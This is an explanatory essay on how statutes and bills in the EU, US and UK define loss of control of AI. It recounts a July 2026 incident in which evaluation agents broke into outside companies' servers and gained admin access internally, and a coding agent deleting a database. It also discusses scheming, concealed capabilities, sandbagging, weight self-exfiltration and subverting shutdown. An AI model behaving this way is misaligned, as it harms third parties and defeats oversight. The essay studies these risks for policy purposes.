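# How laws and bills put the risk of losing control of advanced AI into statutory wording

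## What has to change when a warning becomes a law?

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Computer scientists have written about this possibility since the earliest days of their field, but legislatures took it up much later. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York passed laws on the most capable AI models in 2025. In 2026, members of the United States Congress and the UK Parliament introduced bills that go much further. One bill in each country would ban a kind of AI system that nobody has yet built.

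Researchers can warn about loss of control without saying which system might be involved, when it might happen, or whose failure would lead to it. A statute has to be more specific, because people have to obey it, officials have to notice when they don't, and judges have to decide cases on evidence. Turning a warning into law therefore changes it, sometimes so much that the text no longer mentions the original danger.

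### The fear and its neighbours

A present-day AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes from training and not from rules a programmer wrote. During training, computers run the model on enormous numbers of examples or practice tasks and adjust the numbers inside it, called the model weights, to improve its results. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The company that trains a model is its developer. The operator, which may be a different company, runs the model or a product that contains it. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, that works through a task in many steps without waiting for a person to approve each one. Because nobody wrote the model's behaviour in advance, the developer has to discover it by evaluation, which means giving the model tasks and recording what it does. Some of those tasks are things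 nobody would want a model to do in real use.

Before a debate on 8 January 2026, the House of Lords Library, which writes research briefings for the UK Parliament's upper chamber, described a passive and an active form of loss of control. In the passive form, people stop overseeing a system properly because its decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, because they trust automated answers too much, or because competition pushes them to automate more than they can supervise. In the active form, the system itself undermines the people in charge. A designer might intend this, to do harm or to protect the system from interference. It might also result from misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intended, often because the developer set a goal that captured only part of what they wanted. A misaligned system could be hard to catch if it learned to hide information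 or to do badly on tests of its abilities.

Active loss of control differs from both misuse and ordinary malfunction. When a criminal gets a model to help with a cyberattack, the system does what its user wants, and there is a person to prosecute. When a model invents a court case, it has failed at its task, and its operator can withdraw and repair it. In active loss of control, the system may work very well at something the responsible people did not choose, while their means of stopping it fail or they do not realize they need to stop it. The conduct could be a serious crime if a person did it, but no person has committed it. The CLAIM Act, a discussion draft by Representative Lori Trahan, tries to fill this gap. As the National Law Review explained in *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, it would make developers liable in the civil courts for harm that an AI system causes through conduct that would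 be unlawful for a person.

Misuse, defects and loss of control overlap. Someone who deliberately builds and releases an uncontrollable system has both misused AI and caused loss of control, and a badly chosen goal is, in a sense, a defect. A drafter has to decide which of these cases the law should cover, and experts offer only limited help. The Lords Library reported that experts agreed the systems of the time could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk. Events in July 2026 made the point they agreed on harder to repeat without qualification.

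### The parts of a statute

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, declared on the Senate floor that AI was a national emergency. This had no legal effect because, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, the National Emergencies Act allows only the president to make a formal declaration. The same words from the president, in the proper form, would have had legal effects. The difference comes from a provision that specifies who may act and what happens when they do.

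Regulatory statutes are made of a few kinds of such provisions. One is the definition, which fixes what the rest of the text covers. A useful definition lets a court decide, from evidence that somebody can obtain, whether a particular system meets it. Such a definition is hard to write for superintelligence, an AI system that would exceed human abilities across most cognitive tasks. TechRadar observed in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* that regulators would have to determine when improvement across a broad enough range of abilities becomes unacceptable.

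A law's scope determines who has to follow it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a pending bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, sets its scope with two dollar thresholds. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and would generally cover models whose development took at least $100 million worth of computing power. These figures don't measure danger, but they stand in for it because an accountant can establish them and a company can know in advance whether it is covered.

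A legal duty sets out what someone must do, preferably before anything has gone wrong. The Lieu–Moran bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut down a covered system, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. An inspector could check compliance by asking for a demonstration.

A trigger is an event that makes a further rule apply. Politico's account of the bill lists as triggers conduct that leads to at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, attempts by an AI system to conceal its capabilities or evade shutdown orders, and loss-of-control scenarios. Officials can count deaths and dollars, though only after the harm has happened, but someone has to infer concealment from behaviour that may have an innocent explanation.

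A power lets a named official do something that would otherwise be unlawful once a trigger occurs. Here, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Commerce.

An offence requires an act and, usually, a state of mind such as intent or recklessness. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a pending bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would apply to individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. In March 2026 Britain's House of Lords voted to make it a crime to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson objected that the new offences would "criminalise individuals without requiring intent or knowledge", as de Wolfe reported in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*.

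Penalties have to suit the offender. The Lieu–Moran bill allows fines of up to $20 million a day, which push a company to end a breach while it still can but do little about a disaster that is already over. The Sanders–Casar bill has prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals and, for companies, a penalty that MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* described as forced dissolution.

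Finally, a legislature can give a minister or agency a rule-making power to settle details later. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill would generally cover systems whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that number every year. Such powers let the rules change quickly but make the law less certain. In the March debate, the UK government defended a broad power of this kind, arguing that no stable technological line separates one category of chatbot from another. Baroness Kidron, who had proposed the chatbot offence, called the government's text "limitless in wording but uncertain in application".

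The standard of proof depends on what the statutory wording is used for. An official who issues an emergency order commonly needs reasonable grounds for a belief. A regulator who seeks a civil fine usually has to show that a breach was more likely than not, and a prosecutor has to prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. So a phrase that works well enough as the condition for a temporary order may be useless as the main element of a criminal offence, even on the same facts.

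### One sentence under the test

The sentence "AI could escape human control" is a fair summary of what serious people have said. The Lords Library quotes Sir Ken McCallum, head of the UK security service MI5, who warned in October 2025 of systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Senator Bernie Sanders told the Associated Press that a superintelligence "could act independently of human control", in an interview carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

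The warning that AI could escape human control lacks almost every part of a statute. "AI" gives a subject but no scope, since the word covers a spam filter as well as the largest model. "Could" describes a possibility rather than an event, so there is no trigger and no date from which a deadline could run. "Escape" might mean that an agent reached the internet from a closed network, that someone found a copy of the weights on an outside server, or that a stop command failed, and each would leave different evidence. "Human" leaves open whether the control that counts is the developer's, the operator's, the user's or the government's. "Control" has no degree attached, although most complicated machines are occasionally out of their owners' control for a second or two. The warning also contains no duty, power, offence, penalty or authority to make further rules.

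The most important change is grammatical. In the warning, the subject of the sentence is AI, but a legislature cannot give orders to an AI system or fine it. In a law, the subject has to be a company or a person, and the verb has to be something that company or person can do. The official long title of the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the records of the U.S. Congress (2026) makes this change. The bill would oblige "certain entities" to "maintain a technical capability with respect to shutting down certain technology". The long title does not mention escape, danger or even AI.

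Governments have also published texts that address control of AI without placing legal duties on developers. The 2023 Bletchley declaration, signed by countries at the UK's AI Safety Summit, refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" but places no obligations on developers. UK guidance of 2024 told existing regulators that being able to intervene in a system's operations is vital, but did not require any company to make that possible. In July 2025, RAND, a research organisation commissioned by the UK government, recommended that governments and developers first agree on a clear, shared definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. A purpose clause alone does not create binding requirements either. The one in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a campaign draft, states the aim of preventing superintelligence in the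 United Kingdom, but the binding requirements are in the clauses after it.

### July 2026

Drafters worked mostly from hypothetical cases until the summer of 2026, when a real one occurred. The fullest account is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by OpenAI, the company responsible.

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments, but the agents found ways to get both. According to OpenAI, an agent first messaged others on 12 May, and the first unintended internet access was on 26 May. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance. They made repairs, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

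These evaluations measure how well a model can attack software, and OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Some of the tasks may have had no known solution. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Stuck agents began looking for answers in other companies' systems. On 9 July one broke into an application on the cloud platform Modal. On 10 July another found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the following days agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

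Meanwhile, from 13 July, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation runs. The next day it linked the activity to the Hugging Face break-in, and it disclosed the link publicly on 21 July. It later quarantined the weights of the model that had done most of the damage.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that no human had directed the agents' actions. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period largely excludes the missed signals of May and early July, which Axios reported as its main finding from OpenAI's technical report in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

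This was not misuse, because nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. Malfunction does not describe it well either, because the agents were doing something difficult with considerable skill. In some of their recorded reasoning, they even noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". It is harder to say whether this was loss of control. OpenAI did not correct its agents for about ten days because it did not know what they were doing, but it set about stopping them once it knew. A drafter who takes loss of control to mean a permanent escape would classify these facts differently from one who takes it to mean any serious evasion of oversight.

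Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and their case for it was hasty. Lieu's office named GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, as the one that had gone rogue, and referred to future incidents with "deployed" models. According to OpenAI's August account, an internal model that it never released played the main role, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller one. A law that applied only once a developer released a model would not have covered that internal model.

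Other sponsors drew on a wider set of events. Sanders's office cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to justify his bill, though the incidents were not all alike. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* explains that Anthropic's models apparently had internet access because the company and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other, and that the models had not set out to escape. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had already proposed a "kill-switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, wrote in PoliticsHome that such a power was necessary but had limits, and that superintelligence was the deeper problem. In September he presented a bill to ban superintelligence. That month, Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment for emergency shutdown powers, as ITPro reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

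### Where the texts stand

None of these American or British proposals is law, and the American ones are about to expire. Any bill that has not passed when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will die, and a later Congress can reuse its number. For example, LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists H.R. 9279 of the 118th Congress, on consumer packaging, as "Dead", and in the 119th the same number belongs to an unrelated AI bill. Gioino reports that Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill in January, and Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, also reports that he will reintroduce it next year. The reintroduced bill will have a new number and may have new wording.

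Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will control committees and the agenda, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto what passes. According to Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026), overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. The law firm counted 237 Democratic seats in the House with 51 races undecided, so the party could not reach 290 alone even if it won them all. The Sanders–Casar bill would require federal approval before a company deploys an advanced system, whereas Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. A bill with sponsors from both parties has better prospects. The National Law Review names two such bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, which covers oversight, independent evaluation and reporting. Congress is also much less likely now to override state AI laws,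 according to the Review, which leaves the laws enacted in California and New York as the ones American developers must follow.

The obstacle in London is the government, which declined to support Sobel's ban but was "exploring" narrower action, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. It has also rejected a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Sobel's proposal is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher without government sponsorship, and such bills seldom become law.

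| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union | Adopted 2024 | Law; duties apply in stages |
| Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | California | Signed 2025 | Law, in force |
| RAISE Act | New York | Signed 2025 | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | United States | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Pending bill, in House committee |
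| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Pending bill, in House committees |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | United States | Introduced 23 and 24 September 2026 | Pending bills, in committee; Sanders plans to reintroduce |
| CLAIM Act | United States | 2026 | Discussion draft |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | United Kingdom | Presented September 2026 | Private member's bill, not law; second reading scheduled for 13 November |
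| Kill-switch amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | United Kingdom | Sobel's before September 2026, Clement-Jones's in September | Proposals; government opposed to a kill switch |

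## How do existing laws and bills define loss of control?

The two fullest American definitions of loss of control are in bills that Congress has not passed. California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, uses the phrase without defining it. The European Union's definition is in a voluntary code for companies. These texts variously use the phrase to specify what officials should test for, which risks a company should assess, which events it must report, and when the government can order a shutdown.

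A definition of loss of control can have four elements: a baseline that the system departs from, such as an instruction, an intention or a grant of authority; conduct, such as hiding information or disabling a stop command; the severity of the harm; and whether people can regain control. Omitting any of these elements broadens the definition. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen et al., 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, argues that such definitions are choices that depend on their context, and that changing a few words can alter how far a law reaches.

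### Instruction, intention and authority

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, is a pending bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would create a federal programme to test advanced AI systems. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" has seven alternatives, and any one of them is enough. It covers an AI system that:

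- acts against its instructions or programming;
- departs from rules that its designers or operators set;
- changes operational rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- works outside the scope that designers or operators intended;
- pursues goals other than the ones they intended;
- subverts the mechanisms for overseeing it or shutting it down;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

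An instruction is the easiest baseline to prove, because a court can compare the written order with the record of what the system did. But a trivial order counts as much as a vital one, and the bill has no rule for cases in which designers and operators disagree. Suppose an operator tells a model to write malicious software, and the model refuses because its developer trained it to refuse. Read literally, the bill would treat the system as out of control whether it refused or complied, because refusing goes against the operator's instruction and complying would break the developer's rules.

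A definition based on intended scope covers cases in which nobody thought to give an instruction. Few people would tell a bookkeeping agent not to email customers about their debts at three in the morning, but they would all agree that it shouldn't. But nearly every software defect produces behaviour that nobody intended, so the definition also covers many ordinary malfunctions.

Authorization is a narrower baseline, because a system acts without it only if somebody could have permitted the action and did not. Computer-crime laws use the same idea for human intruders, and companies often keep records of permissions. But if a developer gave an agent full access to a server, the agent may do something disastrous there without exceeding its authorization.

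Only the bill's last alternative mentions harm. The structure of the list suggests that the first six don't require it, because the alternatives are separate and several describe predictable conduct. A company's lawyer might still argue that the word "otherwise" makes the first six examples of harmful, unpredictable behaviour, so that harm is always required.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a pending House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, defines loss of control with one general test and four examples. Lieu's draft for introduction, dated 13 July 2026, describes a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The examples are disobeying instructions, altering safety restrictions without authorization, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to the system's own model weights.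 Disobedience is an example only where it concerns critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context", which excludes most trivial cases.

The draft introduces its examples with "including with respect to", which leaves it unclear how they relate to the general test. If a system alters a safety restriction by mistake, that alone might be enough to meet the definition, or the government might also have to show that the system was pursuing an unintended goal.

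Goals are hard to prove because people have to infer them from behaviour. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who means to train a system to do one thing but rewards something slightly different. If no test distinguishes the two goals, the system passes every test and departs from the intended goal only when conditions change. An official who investigates a failure afterwards has a similar difficulty, because the system may have had the wrong goal, or it may have had the right goal and pursued it badly.

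The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much depends on the level at which someone describes the goal. Solving the cybersecurity tasks that OpenAI had set its agents was an intended goal. Breaking into Hugging Face was not, but a defence lawyer could call it an unintended means to an intended end. A drafter who wants to cover such conduct would do better to refer to unauthorized means as well as unintended goals. (The break-in also happened during an evaluation, and the draft excludes structured testing.)

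The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, defines loss of control to cover the risks of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model can meet this definition without ever misbehaving, for example if its stop command no longer works. Disobeying an order once is not necessarily enough if people can still correct the model. This definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of control than a list of forbidden behaviours is. However, it doesn't specify which humans must keep the ability, so it is unclear whether it covers a stolen model that the thief can control but the developer cannot.

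CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. The Act itself is binding, but its definition of systemic risk does not mention control. It covers risks that are specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

### Evasion, deception and copying

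California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which is in force, addresses control in two provisions. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in the online archive AGORA, reproduces the text. The first provision defines catastrophic risk, which large developers must assess and manage under a published plan. It lists three kinds of model conduct that can lead to such a risk, one of which is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The other two are giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction and, without meaningful human oversight, committing cyberattacks or acts resembling serious crimes. The second provision defines the incidents that developers must report, including "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".

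Evading control implies that the model does something. Loss of control could also result from human failure, for example if a company's engineers lost the only credentials that let them shut a model down. Courts usually give an undefined phrase its ordinary meaning, and they often presume that different phrases in the same statute mean different things. A California court could therefore decide that loss of control covers more than evasion, but developers won't know whether it does until a court rules.

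Deception appears in all four texts, in different forms. S. 2938 has a separate term, "scheming behavior", for behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, such as hiding its true capabilities and objectives or attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. The bill counts scheming, loss of control and attempts at either as an "adverse AI incident", so it still covers a system that tries to disable its monitoring and fails. The Kill Switch Act covers a system that conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. SB 53 applies to a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

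The European code defines deception by its effect. It covers behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, including when a model detects an evaluation and deliberately does badly on it. The American wording mostly depends on the purpose of the deception, so it raises the same problem of proof as an unintended goal. An effect is easier to demonstrate. The word "systematically" excludes isolated errors, but the European definition might still cover a model that confidently repeats the same mistake to everyone who asks.

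Copying is easier to establish than deception because an investigator can look for the file on an outside server and check the access logs, without having to assess intent. The European code uses the term "(self-)exfiltration" for cases where the model itself or an unauthorized person accesses the model's weights or transfers them out of secure storage, and lists it among the serious cybersecurity breaches that companies report.

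### Harm and recovery

Neither American bill makes harm a general requirement for loss of control. The Kill Switch Act's threshold for deaths and economic damage applies to a separate kind of incident. An unintended goal is enough for loss of control even if the system never comes close to achieving it.

*SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes that legislators made to the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They limited some kinds of reportable incident to events that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The phrase "loss of control" is undefined,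 but there will be few arguments about what it covers if the law only applies when someone is hurt. The drawback is that the state may not learn about a dangerous escape that injures nobody.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to grade loss of control by its consequences. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, including those in S. 2938 and the European code. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate a cost. They rated these for severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop).

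The resulting scale has three grades. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. Stix and colleagues would not call a deviation loss of control, and they put its upper limit at about $1.4 billion in damage. They got this figure by adjusting for inflation the $1 billion in losses at which a 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

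The grades are useful for discussion but would make a poor statutory test. Stix and colleagues warn that the boundaries are not exact. The cheapest scenario they plotted would cost about $30 billion, so the scenarios provide no particular reason to draw the lower line at $1.4 billion. They also used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so the two axes carry the same information. An event that has done no damage yet but would be extremely hard to reverse has no obvious place on the scale, though it may be the most important kind for an official deciding whether to intervene.

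The grading helps with the European definition. Read literally, its phrase "reliably direct" would make it a loss of control when a model cheats on a test or an agent buys something without permission. Stix and colleagues argue against such a broad reading, partly because none of the concrete scenarios in the literature is that mild. This is weak evidence of what a legal text means, since people who write scenarios tend to choose dramatic ones. They argue more convincingly that the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant effect on the EU market, and that a small, contained failure cannot have one.

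Some expert definitions also require that recovery be unlikely. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment without legal force, limits loss of control to situations with "no clear path to regaining control". None of the four legal texts has this condition. It would be self-defeating in a law designed to get systems stopped, because proving that there was no way to regain control would also prove that a shutdown order was pointless.

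### Control as a feedback loop

Barrett and colleagues analyse loss of control with a method that engineers use to study accidents in safety-critical industries. In this account, control is lost when a system comes to operate outside its safe limits. A controller keeps a process within those limits by sending commands through an actuator, and it uses a sensor to monitor the process. In a heated room, the thermostat is the controller, the boiler is the actuator, the air in the room is the process and the thermometer is the sensor. For an AI service, the controller might be the operator's staff, who can change the system's instructions, add safeguards or shut it down, and who rely on monitoring to learn how it is behaving.

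This account has the advantage of showing where control fails. Staff may misjudge the model because it has hidden an ability. Their stop command may arrive late, or the model may manipulate the authentication check so that a genuine command appears to come from an impostor. The model may act faster than people can respond. Staff may also refuse to act even when they know they need to, because the organisation has come to depend on the system. When they act, they can still give an unnecessary command, give the right one at the wrong moment, or keep it in force too briefly.

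Several of these failures require no misbehaviour by the AI system, because the loop as a whole can reach a dangerous state even when every part works as designed. Control can also deteriorate before anything visibly goes wrong, as staff grow complacent after a long period without accidents or their understanding of a changing system becomes outdated. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits to find such weaknesses, because an investigation of only the final trigger will miss them.

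In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI appears to have been able to stop its agents once staff tried. The feedback had failed earlier, when some employees saw warning signs in May but the company did not intervene in time. A definition that covers only failed shutdowns, or only disobedience by the agents, would have missed this failure.

The method has shortcomings as a source of legal wording. Barrett and colleagues cover only a simple arrangement, in which people control one AI-based system already in operation, and leave out interactions among multiple agents. They also do not settle whether the method would apply to superintelligence. A law that used the phrase "safe limits" would still need to set those limits or name someone to set them.

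### A precedent from British roads

Other industries' uses of "loss of control" offer little help in defining it for AI. Stix and colleagues found that the phrase can mean a car skidding, an aircraft leaving its flight path, or, in cybersecurity, unauthorized access to personal data. British law on self-driving vehicles is more useful because it defines when no human is in control.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, rather than an individual, controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". The Act defines control as control of the vehicle's motion. These provisions were not yet in force a year after Parliament enacted them, according to the law firm Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

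Under the second condition, a person whose hands are off the wheel still counts as being in control if they are watching the road and ready to take over. The official explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), add that a vehicle is not capable of travelling autonomously if somebody has to monitor it to keep it safe or legal. The assessment also depends on place and circumstances, so a car may be assessed as able to drive itself only on a motorway in daylight.

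This Act lets the government authorize vehicles to drive without human control, and it shifts legal responsibility for how they drive to a company. That company has to satisfy the authorities that it is competent, reputable and financially sound. If a vehicle can drive itself for only part of a journey, it has to give the person in the driving seat a timed request to take over. That person is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, but not for an offence that takes place after the time runs out.

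A drafter of AI legislation could copy the method more easily than the wording. A vehicle's motion is a single, observable thing, and a passenger who chooses the destination plainly does not control it. A general-purpose model has no equivalent, because it might answer questions, write software and approve invoices in the same afternoon, with different people supervising each activity. The law would need to name the activity, the person who should be able to intervene, and what counts as being ready to do so.

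### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to six invented cases. It assumes that each system is large enough for the law to cover, that the events happen outside testing, and that the company running the chatbot gave the formatting order. The SB 53 column shows whether the developer would have to report the event. The answers are interpretations of the text, since no court has decided any of these points.

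| Case | AI Risk Evaluation Act (pending bill) | AI Kill Switch Act (pending bill) | SB 53 (California law) | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Apollo grading (research) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot ignores a formatting order | Yes: it disobeyed an instruction | No: low stakes and no unintended goal | No: nobody was hurt | Unlikely: too minor for a systemic risk | Deviation at most |
| An agent deletes a database, which staff restore in an hour | Yes: it disobeyed or exceeded its intended scope | Unclear: depends on its goal and the stakes | No: nobody was hurt | Unlikely: staff soon recovered | Deviation |
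| A model hides an ability | Yes, as scheming behaviour | Yes, as concealment from monitoring | Only if it subverts controls and raises catastrophic risk | Not by itself: deception is a source of the risk | No grade: no harm yet |
| A criminal's model obeys him | Arguable: its designers did not intend this use | Probably not, if he is the operator | Not as loss of control | No: a human still directs it | Not covered: no malfunction |
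| A model copies its weights and harms nobody | Yes: it exceeded its intended scope | Probably: close to a listed example | No, unless the rule on deception applies | Yes, if people cannot shut down the copy | Poor fit: harmless so far, perhaps hard to reverse |
| Officials gradually stop overriding a system | No: the system does what it should | No: there is no unintended goal | Unclear, and only if someone is hurt | Unclear: they have the ability but don't use it | Outside its scope |

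The database case resembles a real incident that Stix and colleagues mention, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database although its user had told it not to change anything. Under S. 2938, the disobedience is enough to make this a loss of control. Under the Kill Switch Act, the answer would depend on whether the agent was aiming to empty the database or deleted the data in a clumsy attempt to fix something else. The second explanation is much more likely, but the harm to the database's owner would be the same either way. The data was quickly recovered, but that makes no difference under either bill.

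Developers usually discover a model's abilities by evaluating it, so evaluation is also where a model would have the most reason to hide them. A testing exclusion could therefore remove many of the cases that the concealment provisions seem to describe. S. 2938 refers to hiding "true capabilities and objectives", which might be read literally as requiring both. However, its examples are not exhaustive, so other deception of designers or operators would still count.

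A model that helps a criminal is a case of misuse, and most people would not call it loss of control, but the drafts are less clear. Developers commonly forbid criminal use, so a model that helps a fraudster works outside the scope its designers intended, which is enough to meet the definition in S. 2938. Under the Kill Switch Act, the answer depends on who counts as the "operator", a word the draft does not define. A criminal who runs his own copy is probably the operator, and he intended the goal. If he is a customer of a large AI service, neither the developer nor the operator intended his goal, so a model that obeyed him perfectly might meet the definition. A drafter could avoid this by excluding conduct that a user requested and covering dangerous misuse in separate provisions.

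The texts differ most on copied weights. The European code treats self-exfiltration as a serious breach because of what it makes possible. California requires a report of stolen or copied weights only if death or bodily injury results, so an intact copy of a frontier model on an unknown server could fall outside that rule. The provision on deception might still apply, but only if the model had deceived its developer and shown a materially increased catastrophic risk. The European wording is better for a danger that may take months to develop.

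None of the American texts clearly covers the passive form of loss of control that the House of Lords Library described, in which officials stop overriding a system. Suppose staff in a benefits office once rejected a tenth of a system's recommendations and now approve all of them within seconds. The system follows its instructions, pursues the intended goal and deceives nobody. Stix and colleagues excluded the gradual disempowerment of humans from their study because it is too uncertain, but they acknowledged that loss of control can be a "creeping problem".

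The feedback-loop account covers the benefits office, since the controllers no longer give commands when they are needed. A provision modelled on the *Automated Vehicles Act* would cover it too, because the system makes the decisions and nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. An inspector could check how long each official spent on a file and how often anyone changed the outcome. A low rate of changes would not be enough to show that the officials had lost control, because the system might have improved. But if the inspector inserted some obviously wrong recommendations and the officials approved those too, it would be hard to argue that they were still in control.

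### What a broad definition costs

The Department of Energy would use the seven alternatives in S. 2938's definition to decide what to look for when it tests advanced systems and estimates the likelihood of adverse incidents. The definition's breadth therefore matters less than it first appears to. If it includes something trivial, such as a chatbot ignoring an instruction, the department may run a few unnecessary tests. A narrow definition would be riskier, because testers could miss an early sign of trouble that nobody had thought to describe. Companies would be fined at least $1 million a day for not taking part in the programme, withholding information that the department requests, or deploying an advanced system without meeting these obligations, but not simply because a system's behaviour fits the definition.

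Broad wording matters more under the Kill Switch Act. Loss of control is one kind of "covered incident", which a company would have to report within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A company that breaks the rules could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. If it wrongly decided that a deleted database did not involve an unintended goal and reported the event 30 days late, it could be fined up to $60 million. The draft makes an exception for minor or technical violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, but a cautious company would still report almost anything. Officials would then have to find the serious incidents among many reports of failed tasks and software bugs.

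A covered incident would also allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown. The same definition would therefore apply to both routine reports and the closure of a service that many other businesses may use. The draft requires an order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which should prevent the most absurd results, but a company would have to comply while challenging the Secretary's judgement.

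The definitions in the two bills are probably related, since both use very similar language to describe disobeyed instructions, altered operational rules and subverted shutdown mechanisms. Adams and colleagues found that American legislators often reuse definitions of AI, whole or slightly modified, with little attention to the assumptions behind the original. Lieu's draft makes important changes, including the goal test, the limit to high-stakes disobedience and the exclusion for structured testing. But phrases that work as a checklist for testers are still vague for a company deciding whether it is breaking the law.

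The definition would also be hard to fix later. Under the draft, the Secretary could update the meanings of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule every year, but not the meaning of "loss-of-control scenario". As Adams and colleagues explain, the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision weakened federal agencies' authority to interpret unclear statutes. Companies could challenge a shutdown order in the federal appeals court in Washington, whose judges might be the first to decide what an AI system's goal is.

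## How can a law define a superintelligence that does not yet exist?

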